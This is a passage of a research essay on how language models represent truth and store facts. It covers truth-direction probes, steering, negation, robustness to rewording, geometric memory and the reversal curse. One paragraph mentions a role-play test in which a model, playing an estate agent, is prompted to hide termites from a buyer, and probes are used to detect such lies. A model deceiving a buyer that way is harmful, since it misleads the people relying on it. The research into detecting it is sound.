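The first method uses the steering vector from false statements to true ones as its direction, θ. The second is logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, and the third is an unsupervised method. In the 13B and 70B models, all three transferred well. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words.

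Plausibility doesn't explain the transfer either. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of statements about Spanish words correlated with their log probability at 0.95, but the correlation was −0.89 when "not" was added to the statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable endings of nonfactual text, and these probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are improbable.

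### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether the models use this direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the states of false Spanish translations and subtracted it from the states of true ones. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answers. For false statements, the effect is

(D after adding θ − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

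For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones, and 0.59 for false ones after adding θ, the effect is 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model, after adding θ, labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones true.

| Statements that gave the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
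| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable nonfactual text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions from cities work well in both models. In the last row, however, the plausibility direction had a larger effect in the 13B model than the direction from number comparisons, even though plausibility probes are poor at classifying truth. The choice of test statements may explain this. Truth and plausibility nearly coincide for Spanish translations without "not", so pushing a state towards "plausible" could have much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". Negated translations would be more informative, because the two directions should push the answers in opposite ways.

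The method used to find the direction also matters. Logistic regression on the same city statements gave effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 in the 13B model, although its probes classified the Spanish translations about as accurately. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the examples, and that boundary tilts away from the truth direction if another feature interferes. An accurate probe can therefore point in a direction that the model hardly uses.

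These experiments always had the model label a statement as true or false, so they don't show that it uses the same direction to answer a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

### Why negation needs a second direction

Probes trained only on statements without "not" often fail on statements with it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions instead of one. Leaving out an average for the topic, they approximate the state for a statement as

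a = τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for statements without "not" and −1 for those with it. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones.

In two dimensions, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). A probe trained only on the two plain statements would use the difference between their states, which points along (1, 1).

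| Statement | State | Score along (1, 1) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Rome is the capital of France | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

That probe separates the plain statements perfectly but gives both negated ones the same score. A probe along t_G gets all four right, but the plain statements alone aren't enough to identify that direction.

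The product τ·p is 1 exactly when the city and the country match, whether or not the sentence contains "not". One can therefore read t_P as recording whether the two names match, and t_G as recording whether the whole claim is true. Marks and Tegmark had similarly suspected that a direction for "close association" interferes with the one for truth.

The formula also accounts for a change they saw across layers. The step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, and the dot product of the two steps is

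4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

This is negative if t_P is longer, zero if t_P and t_G have the same length, and positive if t_G is longer. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and finally in similar directions. On this reading, the model first represents the association between Paris and France and processes the "not" later.

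A general truth direction is also harder to form than a record of whether names match. If a state contained only whether the names match and whether the sentence says "not", the four possible statements would lie at the corners of a square, with the two true ones diagonally opposite, so no straight line could separate true from false. If a linear probe can read truth from both affirmative and negated statements, the model has therefore already combined the name match with the negation.

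Bürger and colleagues tested this mainly on the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, with statements on six topics. The AUC along t_G was 0.98 for plain and negated statements together. A classifier built on t_G and logistic regression were both 94% accurate on topics left out of their training. The t_G classifier also worked on sentences with "and" or "or". On German translations of the statements, which the first author checked by hand, its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than in English. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

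In a further test on role-play, the classifier was 94% accurate on 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In one scenario, the model is an estate agent who must sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. The result is impressive for a classifier trained on sentences like "Galileo Galilei lived in Italy". But the termites exist only in the prompt, so the direction apparently tracks what is true in the described situation.

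The two truth directions together explain only about 10% of the variation in the raw hidden states. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though not about other topics. So other features also correlate with truth within a topic, and a probe trained on one topic can easily pick them up. Bürger and colleagues conclude only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, since other kinds of statement could reveal more dimensions.

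### More capable models handle negation better

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negations. Most of the result depended on the model and not on the type of probe:

| Model | Topics with transfer to negation, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
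| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

In the formula, t_G seems to be longer relative to t_P in more capable models, so even a direction learned from plain statements works on negated ones. The table shows this trend, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5, or better than chance, as transfer, so "six out of six" doesn't mean the probes were reliable.

They also replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, to check whether the probes could find a truth direction in an untrained model. On statements about animals, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned.

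### How training can produce a truth direction

Training rewards a model for predicting text, including false text, so it's not obvious why a model would encode whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a sentence claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation. A model can therefore predict the second statement better if it encodes that the first was false.

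The paper tests this with sequences of four tokens, which could stand for "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a share ρ of the sequences, both capitals are right. In the others, both are random. If a model can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading, then with a large number of possible capitals it saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average when predicting the last token. That is one bit if half the sequences are true. In the paper's main setting, 99% are true and the saving is only about 0.08 bits, yet the model still learned to use it.

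A simplified one-layer model shows how. Once it has learned the capitals, it adds roughly this to the state after the first pair:

−(country) + (country of the capital given) + (right capital for the country) − (capital given)

For "France Paris", the sum is −France + France + Paris − Paris = 0. For "France Lima", it is −France + Peru + Paris − Lima, which has length 2 if the four word vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1. The model in effect compares the capital in the input with the one it has stored.

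A linear probe can't yet separate the true pairs from the false ones, because the true pairs are at zero and the false ones surround them, leaving no place for a flat boundary. The next step in the model divides each state by its length. Suppose every state also contains a constant component of size 1, such as one for the token's position. After the division, this component is still 1 for true pairs but shrinks to 1/√(1 + 4), or about 0.45, for false pairs. A linear probe can now separate them by checking whether the component is above 0.7.

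In a version where the model had to learn all its parameters, training had two phases. The model memorized the right answers within 1,000 batches and gave them even after a false first pair. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after a false pair. Small transformers trained on sentences about real people and places went through the same phases.

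The paper presents this as one possible mechanism, and the evidence from large models is indirect. When LLaMA3-8B read false sentences before an unfinished one, it gave the right ending a probability about 4.6 times lower than after true sentences. Adding a truth vector at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. This result also fills a gap left by Marks and Tegmark, because the direction affected how the model completed a sentence, not only how it labelled one.

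The claim that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text has less support. In 2,913 news articles, pairs of events labelled "certain-false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label is for events that an article presents as not having happened. "The dam did not burst" would receive it even if the report were accurate, so the data show that denials cluster, not that false statements do.

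In the toy model, the truth direction marks as true whichever answer appears most often with a given subject in training. If nearly every training text paired Australia with Sydney, "Australia Sydney" would cancel to zero and the direction would mark it as true. By this mechanism, a truth direction tracks the model's learned associations, which often come from common opinion.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple statements. Bao and colleagues think their probes capture an overlap between the two. To separate them, researchers could train a probe on uncontroversial facts and test it on popular myths that the model can debunk. A new probe trained on the myths would be less informative, because it could pick up differences in style between myths and their corrections.

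### Whether the model's own answer is correct

A user usually wants to know whether the model's answer is right. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference answer, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict that judgment from the hidden state at the end of the answer.

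The probes transferred between three datasets of factual questions but failed between most others. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the cosine similarity between two datasets' probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity transferred better. Neither training on all the other datasets together nor searching for the best weighted sum of their probes solved the problem. Results for Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

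"Orthogonal" is a little strong for some of these pairs. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Azizian and colleagues also used logistic regression, which can give different directions for two datasets that contain the same truth direction, because different features interfere in each. The probes' failure to transfer is harder to explain this way, since it concerns how well they work rather than their angles.

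A more recent study of five small models, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), derived directions for correct answers from questions about science, biology and common misconceptions. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17. So a single direction for all correct answers looks unlikely, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

But this is little evidence for or against a direction for belief. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers accordingly. Its states should represent the answer as true, so a probe for belief would label it true. A probe that detects the error has to use something else, such as signs that the model is unsure or that the question is hard. Those signs could well differ between trivia and arithmetic.

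Bao and colleagues went in the opposite direction, training a probe on simple statements and using it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55.3% were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that it rejected about 7% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones, so it clearly detects something about correctness. It still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, as one would expect if the model represented many of them as true.

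### Reworded statements

In all these studies, the statements were mostly in clean, conventional English. For *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the statements and tested ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on them. They added typos or stray punctuation, inserted negations, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and changed the word order to imitate Yoda's speech in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").

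Most tests of this kind train a probe on the original statements and apply it to the reworded ones, which tests whether the encoding of truth is invariant. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of rewording, which tests only whether truth is still decodable in some way. A failure of the new probe is therefore more serious for the hypothesis.

They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity:

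perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity matched how often the word sequences appeared in training.

Haller and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple statements in their original wording. Linear probes, nonlinear probes and asking the model whether each statement was true all gave an AUC of at least 0.96. All three scores fell as perplexity rose. Scores also fell with rising perplexity on harder datasets, where the nonlinear probe's AUC started between 0.75 and 0.98, and in the other models, though only very slightly in Gemma-3 4B.

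The separation between true and false statements broke down quickly for some history questions in familiar language, but held up well for electrical engineering, a less familiar topic. Haller and colleagues infer that more training text on a subject may not make its representation more robust.

The effect also varied with the type of rewording. Negation hardly hurt the nonlinear probe, which fits with the work of Bürger and colleagues. Translation hurt it more than one would expect, given that perplexity hardly changed.

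### Whether the model lost the fact or failed to read the sentence

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that bad misspellings may stop the model from identifying what a sentence means. "Prais si teh cpaital fo Farnce" splits into unusual tokens, and a model that doesn't retrieve Paris or France from them can't evaluate the claim, even if its knowledge of the capital is intact.

For typos and punctuation, this reply is quite plausible. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are artificial and that natural paraphrases that are unusual enough are hard to produce. They also repeated the test on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, and the AUC fell about as fast. But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, which doesn't show that it understood the reworded versions.

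Translation is a better test, since the sentences should be fluent and modern models read French and Spanish well. But Haller and colleagues used machine translation, which can make a true statement false by mistranslating a name or technical term, while the label stays the same. Bürger and colleagues checked their German translations by hand, and their classifier lost just a few percentage points despite a stricter test, in which it was trained only on English. This much better result makes translation errors a plausible cause of the decline in Haller and colleagues' study, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different languages and statements.

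Researchers could test the two explanations by asking a model to restate each altered sentence in plain English and keeping only the sentences it restates correctly. If the AUC still fell on those, the model would have understood the claims without marking them as true or false in a form the probes could detect. If the AUC stayed high, the earlier drop would have come from the model failing to understand some of the altered sentences.

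The distinction matters little to an overseer, because the mark is unreliable either way. It matters more for a truth space, whose builder could enter every fact in clean, conventional wording.

### Whether scale helps

Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions become more general in larger models. In LLaMA-2-7B, statements about numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false statements in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while the 70B model used the same direction for both. Haller and colleagues' results hint at the opposite trend, since Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of the models they tested.

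These findings can both be right, because one concerns whether a single direction covers different kinds of clean statements and the other concerns whether any probe works on distorted ones. A large model could have a truth direction that covers more kinds of statements but depends more on clean input.

The evidence that scale does harm is weak, though, because it comes mainly from one 70B model and one kind of probe. Llama 3.1 70B has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the 8B version, and a nonlinear probe with twice as many inputs can overfit more easily when the examples are noisy. When Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether statements were true, which requires no trained probe, larger models were slightly more robust. Together with the results on negation, this makes it more likely that scale helps, but none of these experiments included the strongest models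 of 2026.

### Truth within a conversation

A truth direction may also depend on what came before the statement. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. The changes mainly affect information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts are mostly represented as before. Steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

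Some of this flexibility is useful. If a user writes a story in which Rome is the capital of France, a model should treat "Rome is the capital of France" as true in the story. The same applies to the estate agent's termites. Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts could judge answers about a passage in the prompt, where an answer can be correct according to the passage but false in reality.

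But a truth space is supposed to contain facts about the real world. During the story, a model might keep two marks, one for truth in the story and one for truth in reality, with the probe reading whichever is active. Or it might have only one mark, which the story overwrites. A simple experiment would interrupt the story with "In the real world, Rome is the capital of France" and check whether the hidden state returns to the false side. The findings about generic facts give some reason for optimism, since they suggest a conversation doesn't disturb everything at once.

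In some tests, context affects probes less on factual questions. When Bao and colleagues put wrong answers among the examples in a prompt, their probes classified the final answer as true or false almost as accurately as after correct examples. So a few false statements in the prompt don't necessarily make true and false answers harder to tell apart in the hidden states, even though they can make the model less likely to continue with the truth.

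### What the third premise can claim

A defensible version of the premise is that capable models' hidden states mark whether a plain, familiar statement fits what the model has learned or what the context establishes. For such statements, the mark is roughly linear, holds across topics and under negation, and can affect the model's output. These studies have not shown that the mark follows truth where common opinion is wrong.

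That would still be useful for checking entries in a truth space, but much less useful for finding them. An AUC of 0.98 means that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one 98% of the time. If the same figure held within each country, with one right capital and 199 wrong candidates, about four wrong candidates would score above the right one on average.

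## Whether facts are stored in the geometry or in the weights that compute it

The hidden states that mark a sentence as true are gone once the model has processed it, so whatever the model knows between conversations must be in the weights. The circle of months, for example, consists of states that researchers collected by running a model on text about months. They could save those states, but the model's layers would still have to compute the state for a new sentence about March.

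The fourth premise, that the facts are stored in the geometry, could still be true, because one part of the weights, the input table, is itself a geometry. It has a vector for every token. If the vector for "France" already encodes "Paris", "French" and "euro", someone could preserve these facts by copying the table and adding a small network to read it. If later layers supply those facts, the copy would lack them, and keeping the geometry would mean keeping the function that computes it.

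### Lookup memory and geometric memory

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines these two kinds of storage. It treats facts as a graph in which each thing is a node and each memorized pair, such as France and Paris, is an edge. Let Φ(u) be the vector for node u, and let f(u)[v] be the model's score for v as the next token after u.

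In an *associative memory*, the vectors are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular to each other, and a separate matrix W contains the facts:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all memorized pairs

The vector for France is then like a catalogue number. It identifies France, but without W it contains nothing about France.

In a *geometric memory*, there is no separate matrix in the simplest case, and the vectors themselves carry the relations:

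f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Training has to arrange the vectors so that related things get high scores. The score then also reflects how many steps apart two things are in the graph, even if they never occurred together in training.

Suppose a model memorizes the three pairs of neighbours in a row of four nodes, A–B–C–D. If it stores them as a lookup table, A scores 1 with B and 0 with both C and D, so the scores don't show that C is closer to A than D is. To compare those distances, the model would have to look up A's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on.

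The geometric version starts with the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 in the entry for each pair of neighbours.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with factor 0, but it puts all the nodes in the same place. The next eigenvector has a factor of 0.586:

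(0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653)

The first row confirms this for A, since 0.653 − 0.271 = 0.382, which is 0.586 × 0.653 up to rounding. Of all the ways to place the nodes on a line with an average of zero and squares that add up to 1, this one gives the smallest sum of squared distances between neighbours. It puts A and D at opposite ends:

| From A to | Steps | Lookup score | Distance on the line | Dot product |
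|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1.31 | −0.43 |

The distance from A grows with the number of steps, although the data contained no pair with both A and D. However, the gaps between neighbours are 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38, so "one step" doesn't correspond to a single distance.

Distance still separates neighbours from other pairs when there are four nodes, but not when there are ten in a row. The same method then puts the first and third nodes 0.125 apart and the fifth and sixth, which are neighbours, 0.140 apart, so no distance cutoff would classify both pairs correctly. Adding more eigenvectors as coordinates would make retrieval more exact but would also make the vectors longer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accordingly describe retrieval from a lookup as precise and from a geometry as approximate.

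Approximate answers from a truth space may be good enough for listing cities near Paris, but not for naming the capital of France.

### Finding a path without looking up each step

To see which kind of memory models form, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small and mid-sized models on a "path-star" graph, which has a hub with 10,000 separate paths leading out of it. Each path is a chain of nodes that ends in a leaf. The training data mix two kinds of example. In one, the model memorizes every pair of neighbouring nodes in both directions. In the other, it receives a leaf and must give the path from the hub to that leaf. The model is trained on paths to 75% of the leaves and tested on the rest.

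The hard part is choosing the first node after the hub, because there are 10,000 options. A model with a lookup memory would have to start at the leaf and look up each preceding node in turn until it reached the hub, all without writing anything down. Each lookup is easy, but the combination should be very hard to learn. Suppose the path needs five lookups and the model has learned to chain four of them. Its answer is still no better than a random guess, so training doesn't reward the progress. The model would have to find the whole chain at once by chance, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the length of the path.

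Nevertheless, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, the models named the first node for unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy, compared with one in 10,000 for guessing. They did so even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave feedback on that first node alone.

In the learned vectors, nodes on the same path had moved closer together, so the leaf's vector was more similar to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. This suggests the model could pick the hub's neighbour nearest to the leaf, which takes one step instead of five.

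A control experiment supports this explanation. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors at their random starting values and trained everything else, the model still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. They consider this preliminary evidence because they haven't proved that a lookup memory can't learn the task.

The geometry also appeared when they trained models only on pairs of neighbours and never asked for a path. This is puzzling because, in small graphs, a wide model could find a lookup solution in two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. Nor does the geometry take up less space for graphs like this one. They trace the geometry to a tendency of training to favour the graph's leading eigenvectors, but they haven't explained why deeper models learn it instead of a lookup solution.

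Models can store facts in a geometry and use it to answer questions that the training data didn't answer directly. But the evidence comes from experiments on very regular graphs of meaningless symbols, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that extending it to natural language is far from trivial. They also think lookup is enough to explain how models handle unconnected facts. A list of countries and capitals by itself is a graph of 200 separate pairs, with no path longer than one step for a geometry to capture.

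### A table of answers and a small reader

Real entities take part in many relations. France, for example, has a capital, a language and a currency. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how one vector can store all of these facts. In the paper's construction, the vector for France has one block for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. A small feed-forward network selects the block for the relation in the question.

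Suppose France has the vector (1, 0 | 0, 1), where the first block is the code for Paris and the second is the code for French. When the question is about language, the network adds −10 to each number in the first block, which gives (−9, −10 | 0, 1). It then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (0, 0 | 0, 1), which keeps only the code for French. The network contains no facts about France, and the same operations work for Japan.

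Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for N subjects and R relations, vectors of length 6R log N + 1 are enough. The size of the selecting network also grows only with R log N. The facts still add to the parameter count, but they move from the network to the table, which needs a longer vector for every subject.

They then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training finds such a solution. With up to 16 relations, vectors of 128 numbers were enough. When they froze the subject vectors at random values, the models needed vectors of at least 512 numbers to learn all 16 relations. In the models with trained vectors, a linear map for each relation could read almost every answer directly from the subject's vector.

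In their best test, they replaced the facts with new random ones, computed subject vectors that contained the new answers, and kept the rest of the model frozen. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, which a network that had memorized particular answers couldn't have done.

This is the closest thing in these experiments to a working truth space, with a table of entities, a reader that can use it, and room for new entries. It is still a toy version, because each subject's name is a single token and each question contains only the subject and relation. The new vectors also had to follow the arrangement that this particular reader had learned.

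Chains of relations cause another difficulty. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" without writing down an intermediate name, the model needs either a large lookup network or much longer vectors. The longer vectors must contain the answers to all chains of that length. With 16 relations and three steps, that is 16³, or 4,096, answers per subject. In the path-star, a whole path could share one location, but random relations don't allow this. If the model writes down the wife's name first, it can fetch her vector from the table and needs only one step at a time.

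### What the middle layers add

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this structure in real models by training linear probes on five open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each probe took the hidden state at the last token of a name and predicted the output vector for the answer, such as the person's birthplace. In three of the models, on Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer's first token above every other token in the vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%.

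The results at different layers matter more for the fourth premise. Ravfogel and colleagues scored each probe by averaging 1/rank for the right answer, which gives 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the input table and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between 50% and 80% of the way through the model. So the table already contains some of the geometry, but the layers add a good deal to it.

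Even the 0.44 probably overstates how much the table stores about specific people. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" spans several tokens, and at the input the last one carries no information about the others. The probe can predict from the surname that someone called Rossi was born in Italy, but it can't distinguish one Rossi from another. An entity whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own in the table, so the model has to assemble one, and the specific facts about that entity must come from the attention and feed-forward weights.

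There is an established account of how feed-forward networks could supply them. Leaving out some constants, one can write such a network as

F(h) = Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, as Ravfogel and colleagues recount. The network compares each key kᵢ with the hidden state and, when they match, adds the corresponding value vᵢ. One key might respond to France, and its value could push the state towards "Paris". In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal interventions to trace facts about a subject mainly to the feed-forward networks in the middle layers.

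If a matrix works as a lookup, someone can edit a single fact in it. Suppose W turns the key k for France into Wk, which leads to "Paris", and the new value n should lead to "Rome". The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (n − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives W′k = Wk + (n − Wk) = n, as intended. For any key q perpendicular to k, the added term contributes zero, so the facts stored under q don't change. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, makes a similar change to one feed-forward matrix. In a geometric memory, by contrast, moving France towards Rome also changes France's distance from everything else. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect this to limit editing.

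A successful edit is limited evidence of where a fact was stored, because every layer adds to the same running sum, and an edited layer could add enough "Rome" to outweigh a "Paris" that comes from somewhere else. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) cites Hase and colleagues (2023), among others, for the view that methods based on internal states may not reliably show whether a model encodes a fact. A separate test is whether the edit also changes the model's answers to questions that depend on the fact.

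Researchers could compare the input table with the layers more directly by using only single-token names, such as "France". They would switch off the feed-forward networks at that token's position and check whether a probe can still find the capital in later states. If the probe's score dropped to its level at the input table, the feed-forward networks would have supplied the rest. Researchers would also need to control for general damage, for example by checking that the later states still identify the country.

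### The reversal curse

The dot product is symmetric, so Φ(u) · Φ(v) = Φ(v) · Φ(u). If a model stored its facts in the simplest geometric form, it could retrieve each one starting from either item. A lookup matrix lacks this symmetry. If W contains only Φ(Tereshkova)Φ(first woman in space)ᵀ, looking up the name gives the description, but looking up the description gives zero.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models behave much like the lookup matrix. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the name and the description in the same order. Then they asked new questions in both directions.

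| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model didn't give the right name a higher probability than a random name from the dataset. If it had partly learned the connection, the right name's probability should have been at least slightly higher.

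The paraphrases make this result especially relevant to the second premise. The models could answer questions in wordings they had not seen, so what they learned was independent of some features of the wording. But it still depended on which part came first, even though "A is B" and "B is A" are true in exactly the same circumstances.

The reversal curse seems to affect real facts too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Berglund and colleagues are more tentative here because they couldn't see the training data, which probably mentions the celebrity first far more often.

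Models can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so they can use the relation but have difficulty retrieving the fact from their weights. The path-star task shows the opposite pattern, since models fail when the graph is in the prompt and succeed when they have memorized it. The reversal curse also affects geometric memory. On large path-star graphs, models that had learned the pairs in only one direction failed to find paths, though on very small graphs one direction was enough for a geometry to form.

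The training objective explains much of the effect. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a model that predicts text from left to right learns to predict B after A, and the sentence "A is B" gives it no practice at predicting A after B. Changing the objective or the data helps:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama.
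- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Training on each text a second time in reverse, with names kept intact, greatly reduced it.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data and raised a model with 1 billion parameters from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks.

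A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that could reverse facts after training with masked words. Distances between the hidden states and the results of linear probes suggested that these models had stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries.

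Later models are much better at recalling facts in reverse. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it could recall 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason before answering reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any model.

The multiple-choice results are compatible with one-way storage, although Calderon and colleagues conclude from them that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. The model can start from each band and retrieve where it first played, which uses only the forward direction. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, if the model generates candidates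 and checks them one by one.

### Stored but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a more basic way that a fact can depend on its wording. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger's biography, for example, gives her birth city with the words "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ."

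Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could recite the text but answered close to 0% of the questions correctly. Larger models and longer training did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when the models were trained on several versions of each biography that differed in wording or sentence order.

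A nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the hidden state at their name when the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person. With only one biography per person, the attributes were not fully available at the name, and the model had spread them over other words in the text.

Training would allow this because, in the fixed text, the name, the birth date and several familiar words always come before "Princeton". The model can use that whole combination as its key, and nothing forces it to connect Princeton to the name alone. A question contains the name but not the rest of the combination, so the lookup fails. If the birth city sometimes comes before the other facts, the name is the only clue that is always there.

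A model therefore doesn't automatically separate a fact from its form, but learns to when the fact appears in enough forms. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend adding variations, including translations into French. A lack of such variation may explain some of the failures on facts that appear mostly in one language. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that training on varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, made it easier to extract facts about people with only one biography, so what a model learns from common facts can help with rare ones.

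The order of training matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the models answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person. So a model can learn to answer questions about facts it has seen in only one wording if it is trained to answer questions while it memorizes.

Calderon and colleagues looked for the same gap between storage and retrieval in models as large as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in its original context, typically about 100 words of a Wikipedia article cut off just before the answer. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first and 11% to 12% with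 reasoning.

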